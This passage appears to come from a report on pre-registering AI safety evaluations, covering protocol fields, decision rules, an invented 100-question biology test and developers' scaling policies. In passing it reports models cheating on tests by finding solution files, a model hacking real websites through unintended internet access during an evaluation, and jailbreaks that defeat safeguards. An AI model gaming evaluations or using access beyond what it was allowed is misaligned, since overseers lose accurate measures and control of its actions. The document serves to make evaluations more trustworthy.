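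Economists have tested whether the detail of the plan matters. For their 2024 paper, *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook, Hartley and Heyes collected 15,992 test statistics from randomised experiments published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021. They looked for an unusual number of results just past the conventional significance cutoff, which tends to appear when researchers adjust their analyses to reach significance. They found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered experiments. The excess was significantly smaller in registered experiments that also had a complete pre-analysis plan, which sets out the variables and statistical tests beforehand.

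Economists who write thorough plans may be more careful in other ways, so the study does not prove that the plan caused the improvement. That explanation is plausible, though, because an entry that names only the topic and the main outcome lets a researcher make most of the later choices after seeing the data without contradicting the entry.

The 2024 retraction of a paper in *Nature Human Behaviour* showed that even experts can misdescribe what they registered. In *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (2023), Protzko and colleagues described how four laboratories discovered 16 effects and repeated one another's experiments, using rigorous methods that included preregistration. Most of the effects held up. Protzko and colleagues wrote that they had also preregistered their overall analyses, but two outside researchers, Joseph Bak-Coleman and Berna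 Devezer, examined the project's public files and found that they had not.

The team had registered plans for the individual experiments but not for the analysis behind the claim in the title. The journal concluded that the team had chosen outcome measures and analyses after they knew the data. The authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed the journal's other concerns. One of them, Brian Nosek, heads the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry. The journal's reviewers had approved the article, and the error came to light because the records were public and two people read them.

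### How AI tests differ from trials

AI evaluators cannot assume that registration will work for them as it has in medicine, mainly because a trial run can take them far less time and effort. A clinical trial needs patients, doctors, ethical approval and often several years, so few researchers could secretly complete one, look at the result and then register it as new. This practical obstacle gives a medical registration date much of its value, but it disappears when an AI test takes only hours. Late registration in medicine is also usually visible because the entry carries a start date, whereas a private run of a model may leave no trace outside the company.

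Many tests of a public model are inexpensive enough for outsiders to repeat when a result looks suspicious. Doctors can't easily rerun a five-year heart trial, so they depend heavily on the original record. Human uplift studies are closer to medical trials because they need volunteers and are harder to repeat.

Successful registration would also look different in AI evaluation. In medicine and psychology, researchers usually want to find an effect, so a rise in null results suggests that registration is reducing bias. A developer testing for dangerous capabilities may prefer a null result. If registration reduced that bias, tests would find dangerous capabilities more often, and a run of reassuring results from registered tests would not be evidence that registration was working.

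Medical deadlines would be too slow for AI evaluations. A developer may decide whether to release a model within weeks of testing it, so a report a year later could not inform the decision and might concern a model the company had already replaced. A check after publication, like COMPare's, would also come too late to affect a release, unless someone with access to both the plan and the results did it beforehand.

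AI developers also face less pressure from publishers. Medical researchers need to publish in journals to advance their careers. Drug companies need regulators to approve their drugs, so they submit trial protocols and can sometimes agree on a trial's design with the regulator in advance. An AI developer publishes its own model report, so no editor can refuse it for lack of a registered plan.

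## What the protocol has to specify

In economics, pre-registration seemed to reduce p-hacking only when it came with a complete analysis plan, so what an AI evaluation protocol specifies matters as much as when it is registered. The protocol should settle every choice that could change the result. If a second team could follow it exactly and still reach a different verdict for reasons other than chance, at least one entry is too vague.

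### The question and the model

The first entry gives the purpose of the test and the decision that depends on it. For example, the purpose could be to find out whether the model can help a novice fix a failed virology experiment, and the entry would include what the developer will do if it can. "To assess biological risk" is too loose, because a developer that disliked the score could later say the test was only exploratory research. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also tells evaluators to define the capability precisely and list the aspects they leave out. This stops them from presenting a result on one narrow skill as a finding about a whole field.

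Evaluators who build a new test can register even earlier. The checklist in *Evaluation Cards* covers whether the builders registered their scope, intended claims and rules for choosing tasks before they finished building the test. It also covers whether the test needs ordinary use of the model, access to its weights (the numbers that training produces) or access to its internal activity.

The protocol should identify the exact model. Vaccaro asks for the full version name, such as gpt-4-0125-preview. If researchers reach the model through a company's API (the interface that lets other software send it requests), the protocol should also give the API version and the date of access, because providers can change how a model behaves without renaming it. It should name the company that hosts the model too. According to the International Network, two hosts can serve the same model with materially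 different capabilities, for example because one has compressed it to save memory. If the entry gives only "GPT-4", the evaluator can try several versions and hosts and report the most convenient one. If the model doesn't exist yet, the protocol can give a rule for choosing it, as the p-hacking study did.

The protocol must also specify whether the model's safeguards will be on and whether the testers will try to get around them. Either setting can be reasonable, but McCaslin and colleagues point to model reports that give results only with safeguards on, which can make a model look less dangerous than it will be once somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats the safeguards. If the protocol doesn't specify the setting, a developer can run the test both ways and publish only the results from the run in which the model refused to answer.

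### The effort and the questions

Elicitation is the hardest entry to write, because nobody knows the best prompt until they have tried some. Vaccaro wants the registered plan to include the exact wording of every prompt, including any worked examples, since small changes in wording or formatting can shift a model's behaviour. That works for an experiment with a fixed prompt. But an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability has to search for a good prompt, and can instead register who will search, for how long, with which tools, and how they will choose the best prompt.

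The search needs its own questions. The International Network describes tuning a prompt on the same questions that produce the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

- two to five questions for trying things out by hand
- 70–80% of the questions for tuning prompts and settings
- 20–30% for the final score, which nobody looks at during tuning

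These shares are a rule of thumb, and a team with a very large question bank can tune on a smaller share. The team should settle the prompt and settings before it opens the final set.

The same entry should state the budget, including the engineers' time, the limits on tokens and computing resources, and the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering. If the entry promised only "reasonable effort", testers could stop after one plain prompt to get a low score or keep going for weeks to get a high one.

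Naming a benchmark does not fully specify the questions either. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory protocols that OpenAI changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions for its o3 report. OpenAI had a good reason, to make the test harder and more realistic, but an evaluation protocol that specified only "ProtocolQA" would have allowed either format. The protocol should state the version, the format, the number of questions, and how the team will choose them if it isn't using them all. Otherwise the team could drop a topic after seeing how the model did on it.

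The protocol has to specify how attempts will be combined as well as how many are allowed. A limit of "up to ten attempts per question" lets the evaluator report the first answer, the best answer, the average score or the most common answer. The choice should depend on the evaluation's purpose, for example whether the concern is a persistent attacker or a user who asks once and trusts the reply.

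### From answers to a score

If people grade the answers, the protocol should describe the graders' qualifications, include the marking guide and specify how disagreements will be settled. If a model grades them, Vaccaro asks for its version, its exact instructions and a plan for cases where it refuses to grade. The International Network adds that people should check a representative sample of the model's grades. The protocol should also state how much disagreement the team will tolerate and what it will do if disagreement exceeds that level. Without these details, an evaluator could switch graders after seeing the score, or look for grading errors only when the score was unwelcome.

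A baseline is the performance that a model's score is compared with, usually that of people or an earlier model. McCaslin and colleagues note that a report may say a model scored "above human average" without saying how expert the humans were. Students and professors would give very different averages. The people may also answer only part of the test, as SecureBio says its experts often do. The entry should therefore state who takes part, which questions they answer, how long they have and which tools they may use. For an earlier model, it should say whether the team will retest it or copy an old score.

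A model may also give no usable answer because it refuses, the software crashes, or the output is cut off or unreadable. How an evaluator counts refusals can reverse a ranking, as in SecureBio's molecular biology test. Models sometimes cheat, for instance by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file left in the test environment. A line such as "we will exclude invalid responses" lets the evaluator decide what counts as invalid after seeing the scores.

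The protocol should name one primary measure, the number on which the conclusion depends, and set out the analysis that produces it. "We will measure performance" could mean the overall score, the score on the hardest questions or the gain over last year's model, and one of these will usually look better than the others. The protocol also has to state the sample size (the number of questions or participants) and why that is enough. Teams that plan to compare several prompts or models should list and report all of them, as Vaccaro recommends. The protocol should also include the rule that turns the primary measure into a decision.

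The protocol needs a stopping rule that defines when testing ends. A rule such as "until the results are stable" would let an evaluator stop when the results happen to be favorable. The same entry should cover reruns. The International Network advises evaluators to investigate when early results differ substantially from a developer's published scores, since the host may be serving a faulty copy of the model. The protocol should specify how large a difference will trigger a check, and the team should apply that threshold whether the early results are higher or lower than the published scores.

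### Before and after the test

The pilot history shows readers how the team arrived at its plan. Vaccaro's template has researchers report how many prompts they tried, which models they used and whether the early results shaped their hypotheses. Trying fifteen prompts is legitimate, but readers should know if the registered prompt was the only one that gave the expected answer. Writing only "We ran a small pilot" conceals this. A team can still lie, as Vaccaro accepts, but lying is riskier if the team must also share its logs. The International Network recommends labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, which makes an honest history easy to compile.

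The last entry records who will publish what, and by when, whatever the result. Without it, a developer can keep a bad result to itself. There are sometimes better reasons for secrecy. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) discussed 16 human uplift studies with the researchers running them for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, because of proprietary or security concerns. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer give dangerous details to an independent third party and print that party's statement in the model report. The protocol can name the third party.

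Evaluators can also draft the report in advance. The International Network's definition of pre-registration includes reviewing and approving draft reports of results before the evaluator starts setting up the model. Leaving blanks for the numbers in the draft makes it awkward to drop a result later.

### A protocol for the 100-question test

The protocol below is invented for the earlier example, in which a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores at least 50% on a test of dangerous knowledge. A real protocol would attach the script, the grader's instructions and the marking guide.

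| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | To find out whether Model M scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If it does, the developer adds the promised safeguards before release. |
| Model | Checkpoint M-0412, on the developer's servers. If the developer decides to release a different checkpoint, the evaluator tests that one too and publishes both scores. |
| Safeguards | Off. The developer supplies a copy of M-0412 trained without refusals and turns off its filters. The testers attempt no jailbreaks. |
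| Elicitation | Two engineers spend five working days trying up to 20 prompts on the tuning questions. The prompt with the highest score goes into the final test. No web access, and at most 8,000 tokens per answer. |
| Questions | A private bank of 400 short-answer questions. A script picks 4 at random for checking the setup, 296 for tuning and 100 for the final test. The team opens the final 100 only after settling the prompt. |
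| Attempts | One per question. |
| Grader | Model G, version 3.1. Before the final test, two biologists agree marks for 50 tuning answers. If the grader differs from them on more than two, the biologists mark the final test instead. |
| Baseline | Five biologists from outside the project answer the same 100 questions with web search but no AI, in up to 20 hours each. Their average does not affect the decision. |
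| Missing answers | The team reruns a question up to three times if the software crashes. Refusals, unreadable answers and repeated crashes count as wrong. If marking them all right would bring the score to 50, the developer adds the safeguards. |
| Measure and analysis | The number of correct answers out of 100. The report gives a 95% confidence interval, which does not affect the decision. |
| Sample size | 100 questions. The evaluator accepts that a model with a true rate of 55% has about a 13% chance of scoring below 50. |
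| Stopping rule | One pass through the 100 questions, with no second run. |
| Pilot history | The evaluator tried 11 prompts on two earlier checkpoints, using 60 old questions that are not in the bank. The best scores were 31% and 38%. |
| Publication | The evaluator publishes the score, the settings and any deviations within 30 days, or by the release date if that is sooner. The questions stay private. |

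Critics could object to several of these entries. Allowing only one attempt per question gives little evidence of what a determined attacker could do. A 13% chance of wrongly clearing the model is high for a safety decision, and a final test of 400 questions would cut it to about 2%. The rule on missing answers could also lead to unnecessary safeguards on a model. But critics who see the plan early can raise these objections while it is still easy to change, and before anyone knows which side a change would favour.

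### PREP-Eval and two other guides

PREP-Eval, the protocol by Carro and colleagues, sets the entries within a whole project. They modelled it on CRISP-DM, a standard for data-mining projects from the late 1990s, and divided it into six phases:

1. Goals and objectives: why the team is running the evaluation, what it will test and what resources it has.
2. Evaluation design: which methods it will use and how it will analyse the data.
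3. Project plan: the stages, timeline and expected outputs.
4. Data collection: setup, pilots and the full run.
5. Data analysis: a first look at the data, then the planned analysis and checks on it.
6. Conclusions and review: findings, lessons and the final report.

The team registers its work twice. At step 3.2, it files everything from the first three phases in a time-stamped repository. At step 6.4, it adds the final report and explains every deviation from the plan. Carro and colleagues call these two filings the desirable minimum, and suggest that teams wanting more flexibility keep a running record in a version-control system such as GitHub.

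PREP-Eval puts pilots and marking guides in phase 4 and the rules for excluding data in phase 5, all after the first registration. A team could therefore follow PREP-Eval and still choose its grading rules after filing the plan, and its exclusion rules after collecting the data. It would have to document those choices, so a careful reader could discount them. Evaluators would do better to run pilots and settle both sets of rules before they register.

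Carro and colleagues apply PREP-Eval to six cases. Three go through all six phases: finding prompts that make GPT-3 produce false statements, testing whether groups of AI agents treat one another fairly, and measuring the abilities of language models that incorporate metacognition (roughly, monitoring their own thinking). The other three, which stop at phase 3, cover a customer-service agent, a check on how varied a set of test cases is, and a choice between two face-recognition systems. The face-recognition case is hypothetical, and the other five reconstruct existing studies. Carro and colleagues sometimes had little information about those studies and say they may have misread some details. The six cases therefore don't show whether a team can follow PREP-Eval from the start, or whether doing so changes the team's results.

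PREP-Eval also only partly suits frontier testing. Carro and colleagues wrote it mainly for small and medium-sized teams and doubt that it covers everything a large developer must do for a frontier model. They advise against using it on very short timelines, a serious limitation when an outside tester may have only days with an unreleased model. The protocol leaves open how evaluation results should affect a release.

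Two of the ten authors, Carlos Mougan and Wout Schellaert, work at the European Commission's AI Office. The paper states that its views are personal, so their involvement does not mean the Commission has endorsed PREP-Eval.

Vaccaro's template is narrower and is meant for experiments that treat AI agents like participants in a psychology study. It therefore sets strict requirements for how researchers run the model but covers how the results will be used in less detail. Researchers provide their exact prompts, disclose their pilots and declare which analyses are confirmatory. For each confirmatory analysis, they name the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it.

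RAND's 2025 suggestions, by Patricia Paskov and others, cover both benchmarks and human uplift studies. According to Carro and colleagues, the suggestions include pre-registration as a gold standard at the design stage. McCaslin and colleagues describe them as a checklist that includes registering the analysis, specifying the prompting techniques and computing budget, and giving baseline scores for comparison. Paskov is also an author of PREP-Eval, so its agreement with the RAND suggestions is not independent support.

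The table compares what evaluators settle in advance under each of the three. A dash means the item does not appear in PREP-Eval's first three phases, Vaccaro's account of the template, or McCaslin and colleagues' short summary of RAND's checklist. The full checklist may cover more.

| Field | Carro and colleagues | Vaccaro | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and decision | Goals, stakeholders, setting in which people will use the system | Hypotheses | – |
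| Model | Name and version, where available | Exact version, API version, access date | – |
| Safeguards | – | – | – |
| Elicitation and budget | Resources in general terms | Verbatim prompts, settings, token and time limits | Prompting techniques, computing budget |
| Questions | Methods and data, with reasons | All prompts and planned variants | – |
| Attempts | – | Retry limits | – |
| Grader | Whether a model will grade | Version, instructions, handling of disagreements | – |
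| Baseline | – | – | Comparison scores |
| Missing answers | – | Exclusion rules | – |
| Measure and analysis | Metrics, analysis, treatment of uncertainty | Main outcome, statistical test, decision rule | Analysis |
| Stopping rule | – | Rules for moving between stages | – |
| Pilot history | – | Prompts and models tried, effect on hypotheses | – |
| Publication | Expected reports and data | Whether and where to share outputs, data and code | – |

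Someone evaluating a frontier model could take the purpose and planning entries from PREP-Eval and the technical entries from Vaccaro, but would still have to add entries for the safeguards, the baseline and a full stopping rule.

### Uplift trials and red-teaming

A team running an automated benchmark can fill in every field, because software administers fixed questions and the team controls nearly everything else. A human uplift trial also needs entries about the participants. Carro and colleagues say PREP-Eval is less directly applicable to such trials, which may need a protocol closer to those in psychology and the social sciences.

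The protocol should also state the trial's purpose. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that studies often measure how well people use AI for a task now, when the safety question is how well they will use it a few years after release, once they have had practice. If the protocol doesn't specify which of these the trial is meant to measure, the team can present a small effect as reassurance about the future. The team should also say whom it will recruit, how much experience with AI they should have and what instruction they will get, since beginners may get little out of a capable model.

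If the provider updates the model during the trial, later participants receive a different treatment from earlier ones. The best remedy is to use a fixed copy of the model for the whole study. If the researchers can't get one, the protocol should specify what they will do after an update, such as analysing the two periods separately.

The group working without AI is hard to keep separate, because its members can often open a chatbot in another window. A protocol that says only "The control group will use the internet" leaves the team to decide later what to do about members who used AI. Keeping them in the comparison will tend to shrink the measured effect of AI, and dropping them could distort it in either direction, because people who cheat may differ from the rest. The protocol should define which tools are allowed, how the team will detect breaches, and how the analysis will treat participants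 who break the rules or drop out. Sample size also deserves particular care, since the 16 studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

Open-ended red-teaming allows much less planning. Testers base each prompt on the model's last reply, so they can't list the prompts beforehand. The team can still commit to four things.

- Scope: which harms the testers will look for, in which version of the model and with what access.
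- Effort: how many testers, with what expertise and tools, for how many hours.
- Reporting: what they will record, including failed attempts, and how they will rate the seriousness of a finding.
- Escalation: who must hear about a serious finding, how quickly, and whether testing stops in the meantime.

Readers most need the protocol to be specific about effort, because "Experts found no serious problems" could describe one afternoon or three months of work. Without a fixed scope, the team could exclude an embarrassing discovery as out of scope, and without an escalation rule, a manager could withhold it until after the release. Even under a good protocol, finding nothing shows only that these testers failed to find a problem with this much effort.

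Once red-teamers find a weakness, they can measure it with a more conventional test. The GPT-3 case in PREP-Eval includes such a step. In the original 2023 study, Casper and colleagues trained a system to write prompts that would draw false statements from GPT-3. They then compared 100 of its prompts with 100 ordinary ones. GPT-3 completed 74% of the system's prompts and 30% of the ordinary ones with obvious falsehoods.

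Carro and colleagues' reconstructed plan sets a target of more than 70% and asks for "some diversity" in the prompts. Because they wrote it after the study had reported 74%, meeting the target proves little. Most of the prompts turned out to be about US politics or Russia, but the plan included no measure of diversity, so Carro and colleagues could not say whether the study had met the diversity goal. They recommend that a future version define such a measure.

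## Setting thresholds and decision rules before testing

A target written after the result is known, like the 70% in the reconstructed GPT-3 plan, can be chosen to fit the result. A protocol for a safety test should therefore state, before testing begins, the capability threshold in words, the test score that will count as reaching it, and what the developer will do if the model reaches it. Developers' published policies usually describe the threshold and the action but leave out the score.

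Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, sets a threshold for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. The policy does not specify a test for this threshold or a score that would count as significant help. For systems that reach the threshold, Anthropic plans to filter the model's answers, control who may bypass the filters, and secure against theft.

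Suppose a developer registers only that wording, then gives its model a laboratory troubleshooting test. The model scores 58% and a group of biologists averages 55%. The developer could conclude that a model that outscores biologists must be a significant help to a novice, or that multiple-choice questions overstate practical skill, so the model is not a significant help. Both conclusions fit the registered text. Registering a threshold score without the action it triggers is also inadequate, because the developer could admit that the model had reached the threshold and then decide that this called only for more research.

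The AI Security Institute aims to define scores in advance for each threshold, though in 2024 it expected to revise both its tests and its risk models along the way. It starts with the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, because these determine which scores matter. In cybersecurity, for example, the institute found that a model's performance can vary greatly between areas. A low score in one area therefore does not rule out a dangerous capability in another, and a decision rule based on a single average could miss it.

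The institute also outlined a rule for deciding how much to test. Quick automated tests come first, and concerning or surprising findings trigger more intensive work by human experts. The institute did not say what score would count as concerning, or whether the quick tests might miss dangers that the longer ones would catch.

### Three rules for the 100-question test

In the 100-question example, the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more. That promise doesn't specify how to account for a score's margin of error. A score of 45 out of 100 has a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 55%. A model with that score is cleared if the rule requires only the score to be below 50%, but not if it requires the whole interval to be below 50%. The two rules give different results for every score from 41 to 49.

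A developer could also clear the model unless the whole interval lies above 50%. The rule would clear a model that scored 59. In a report, this rule might appear as "we found no significant evidence that the model exceeds the threshold".

| The model is cleared if | Scores that clear it | Chance of wrongly clearing a model with a true rate of 55% | Chance of needless safeguards for a model with a true rate of 45% |
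|---|---|---|---|
| The score is below 50% | 0–49 | 13% | 18% |
| The whole interval is below 50% | 0–40 | 0.2% | 82% |
| The interval is not wholly above 50% | 0–59 | 82% | 0.2% |

Each rule is statistically defensible, and the choice between them depends on which mistake is worse. A developer may accept many unnecessary safeguards to avoid clearing a model that could help someone make a weapon. But a developer that chooses its rule after seeing a score of 45 can pick the verdict it prefers and defend it as normal practice. The invented protocol therefore stated that the confidence interval would not affect the decision.

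Even the formula for the interval can change the verdict. For a score of 40, the strictest rule clears the model if the upper limit is calculated with the usual approximation (49.6%), but not with the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method (50.3%). On a longer test, these choices affect the verdict for a narrower range of scores. With 400 questions, the two stricter rules disagree only for scores between about 45% and 50%.

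### What STREAM asks developers to state

Criterion 6(ii) of STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, covers decision rules. To earn partial credit, a model report must state what results or other evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion. If a developer argues that low scores on easy tests show its model is below a risk threshold, it must state what combination of results would have put the model above that threshold. For full credit, the report must also state whether the developer registered this interpretation, either publicly or with a credible third party.

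STREAM's reporting template offers "was not" as an answer, so a developer can apparently earn full credit by admitting that it registered nothing. This makes sense for a standard that grades how openly developers report their tests, but full marks on the criterion are no evidence that the developer chose its rule in advance.

Another criterion is that the developer state which score ranges would indicate that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it set them before or after the test. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates average 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill, because the test is much easier than real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more is only weak evidence that the model has the skill, so the developer must test further. A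 protocol with a cut-off like this should also specify the further tests and whether the developer will delay the release until they are finished. Otherwise the developer could keep testing until it got a reassuring result.

For criterion 6(ii) itself, the invented developer sends its rule to the UK and US government institutes before it starts testing. It will move the model up to a risk tier called "Elevated Concern" if at least three of these five conditions hold:

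1. The model beats the average human expert on two or more chemical or biological benchmarks.
2. Novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help.
3. Red-teamers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time.
4. Internal testing finds a "major" increase in threat in four or more scenarios.
5. More than half of an expert panel judges that the model needs stricter protections for safe release.

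The rule leaves room for judgement because the panel can weigh any evidence it likes, but the developer has committed in advance to how much the panel's vote will count.

The example still has loopholes. It doesn't say who chooses the panel or which benchmarks count, and a model is more likely to beat the experts on two of ten benchmarks than on two of three. The five conditions also have equal weight, so a model that beat experts on every benchmark and improved novices' performance by 60 points would stay in the lower tier if it narrowly missed the other three. Better filters could move a model down a tier without changing its underlying capabilities, which is reasonable if the tier measures risk but misleading if readers think it measures capability. The institutes could raise these objections when they received the rule, before anyone knew which verdict a change would favour.

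### What developers have published

Anthropic used to commit to more in advance than it does now. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy in 2023 set capability levels and the protections each one required. Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place before reaching the next level.

In October 2024 the company stopped relying on evaluations specified in advance and said it would instead argue that each model was far enough from the thresholds. It said predefined tests could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. It also dropped a fixed sixfold safety margin because it considered the science too immature to determine how large the margin should be. In March 2025 it abandoned a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by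 the time it had built models at the level below.

In its current policy, Anthropic says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. The company has also loosened its commitments about how it will act. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or had the required safeguards. The 2026 policy separates the company's own plans from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot follow alone. Anthropic promises to delay development in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors and cannot make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe.

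OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* links thresholds to actions more firmly. OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. A group of the company's leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs, so "sufficiently" remains a matter of judgement. In May, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The company also sets indicative scores before running some tests.

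The wording of a threshold can exclude a real danger. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks vague and objects that it requires the AI to automate the work. A model could make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them. OpenAI can reduce this problem by acting before a model reaches the threshold, which makes the exact cut-off less important, although someone still has to decide when a model is close. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and expanded testing. It has since said it is applying the same principle to advanced cyber capabilities.

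Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, also describes its "critical capability levels" in words. The company pairs them with early-warning tests, each with an alert threshold that a model should cross before it reaches the dangerous level. This structure is the closest of the three to a score set in advance. Outsiders can check that the company kept to an alert threshold only if it filed the number with someone else before the test.

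### When a threshold changes

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on 26 May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old wording applied to any AI able to "significantly help" people seeking such weapons. Under the new wording, a model meets the threshold only if it could replace scarce experts. Anthropic concluded in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might give significant uplift to relevant threat actors but did not meet the new threshold. On a plain reading, those models may well have met the old one.

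Anthropic says it rewrote the threshold to more closely match the threat it was worried about. The new text is more precise in some respects, describing a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The change came about seven weeks before 15 July, the last date the August report covers, so Anthropic did not make it in response to the finished report. The dates don't show what the company had already learned from internal tests. If Anthropic had registered a score for "significantly help", readers could now check whether the models had reached that score.

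The change also had a precedent in October 2024, when Anthropic downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, to a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing. Anthropic had decided that the capability, at the level it first specified, did not require stricter safeguards. This may have been the right decision, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer changed a rule because it learned more about the risk or because the rule was inconvenient.

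### A number that did not settle the question

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the only one in its policy with a numerical rule. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one, measured against the fastest pace Anthropic had seen over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research. For example, if capability, measured in effective computing power, had been growing ninefold a year, it would have to grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

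In November 2026, people applying this threshold came to different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The next day, Cotra (2026) wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in its investigation.

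According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in its 9 November system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that the company had met the threshold, because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card covers one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

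The policy allowed this range of answers because it named no index for measuring progress. It counted both observed and expected doublings, but didn't say how confident Anthropic had to be in a forecast. It also left unclear how much of the doubling had to come from automation. Outsiders could not resolve these questions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A registered rule could have specified the index, the baseline period, the required confidence and who would decide.

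Anthropic had already revised this threshold in April and July 2026. In the July revision, it decided that AI tools would not meet the threshold if they made research much faster than it would otherwise be but other obstacles kept overall progress level or slowed it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to put into practice. Writing the rule before the evidence arrives raises such questions before a release depends on the answer, though it does not make them easy.

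### Fixed cut-offs and judgement

Anthropic's difficulties also support the argument for leaving some decisions to judgement. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations of automated research have saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that such capabilities are getting harder to measure. If every new model scores 98%, a cut-off of 80% chosen two years earlier will classify all of them as dangerous, whether or not they are.

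Some findings don't fit any rule that evaluators would think to write. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz describes an Anthropic evaluation in which the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, including three incidents when it hacked real websites. A sensible developer would want to act on such a finding whatever the model's official score.

But unregistered judgement is hard for others to check. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, partly based on a survey of how people used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because other evidence had appeared since, including its own evaluations. It would probably have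 disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

Developers can register a judgement-based process by setting a default rule and committing to explain any departure from it. In the 100-question example, a score of 50 or more would normally lead to extra safeguards. A named panel could overrule this default only if it published its reasons before the release. The protocol could let the panel add safeguards on its own but require an outside evaluator's agreement before the panel waived them. It could also specify a harder test to use if earlier models had scored above 90%, and whether a human uplift study would outweigh a benchmark if their results conflicted.

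Companies can also decide in advance how to handle disagreements over a risk rating. In another hypothetical example from STREAM, three of a safety team's eight members dispute the rating. Under an existing procedure, the dispute goes to three outside experts, who back the majority by two to one. The company's leaders keep the rating but add monitoring and bring forward the next evaluation.

A default rule would do little if the developer explained away every inconvenient result. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or otherwise ignore a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to act cautiously when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones, but he wants much stronger reasons for doing so when a decision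 is already pending. Registration lets readers count how often a developer departed from its default and in which direction, though it cannot supply the reasons for departing.

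## Where to lodge the protocol

A developer that registers a default rule needs somebody else to hold the document. The choice of holder affects who can read the plan before the results are in, who can act if the developer ignores it, and how much an attacker can learn from it. No holder does well on all three. If the plan is public, anyone can check it, but someone could also train a model on its questions. A confidential filing protects the questions, but the public has to trust whoever holds it.

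### Five places compared

| Place | Who can read the plan | Who can enforce it | What leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public registry, such as OSF or AsPredicted | Anyone, once the entry is public | Nobody, unless a journal or funder insists | Everything in the entry |
| Embargoed entry on OSF | The evaluator and people it chooses, until the embargo ends | Nobody, unless a journal or funder insists | Nothing at first, everything within four years |
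| Dedicated registry for AI evaluations | Anyone for basic details, approved readers for the rest | The registry, if a law or contract gives it a penalty to use | That a developer is testing a model for a particular danger |
| Government institute | Its staff and any agencies it shares the plan with | The government, if it has legal power over the developer | Little, unless there is a breach or a successful records request |
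| Private auditor or review board | Named people under a confidentiality agreement | The developer's own board, or a court if the contract allows | Little, unless there is a breach |

A general registry is the easiest choice. It is free, dates the plan independently and works well for tests that use public questions. But its staff don't judge whether an entry is specific enough or follow up on missing results. AsPredicted also keeps an entry private until its author publishes it. A developer could file five versions of the 100-question protocol, each with a genuine date and a different cut-off between 40% and 60%, then publish only the one that produced the verdict it wanted. Readers can rule this out only if the developer has to disclose every entry it filed for the same model.

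An embargo on OSF makes the trick harder, because embargoed entries become public after four years at most. That is still a long time in frontier AI. Developers were releasing new frontier models every few weeks or months in 2026, according to the *Complaint* (2026) by Protect Democracy, a US non-profit suing for government records on AI testing. An evaluator can avoid the long wait by ending the embargo on the day the developer releases the model, but this doesn't help with questions about weapons, which may be just as dangerous in four years.

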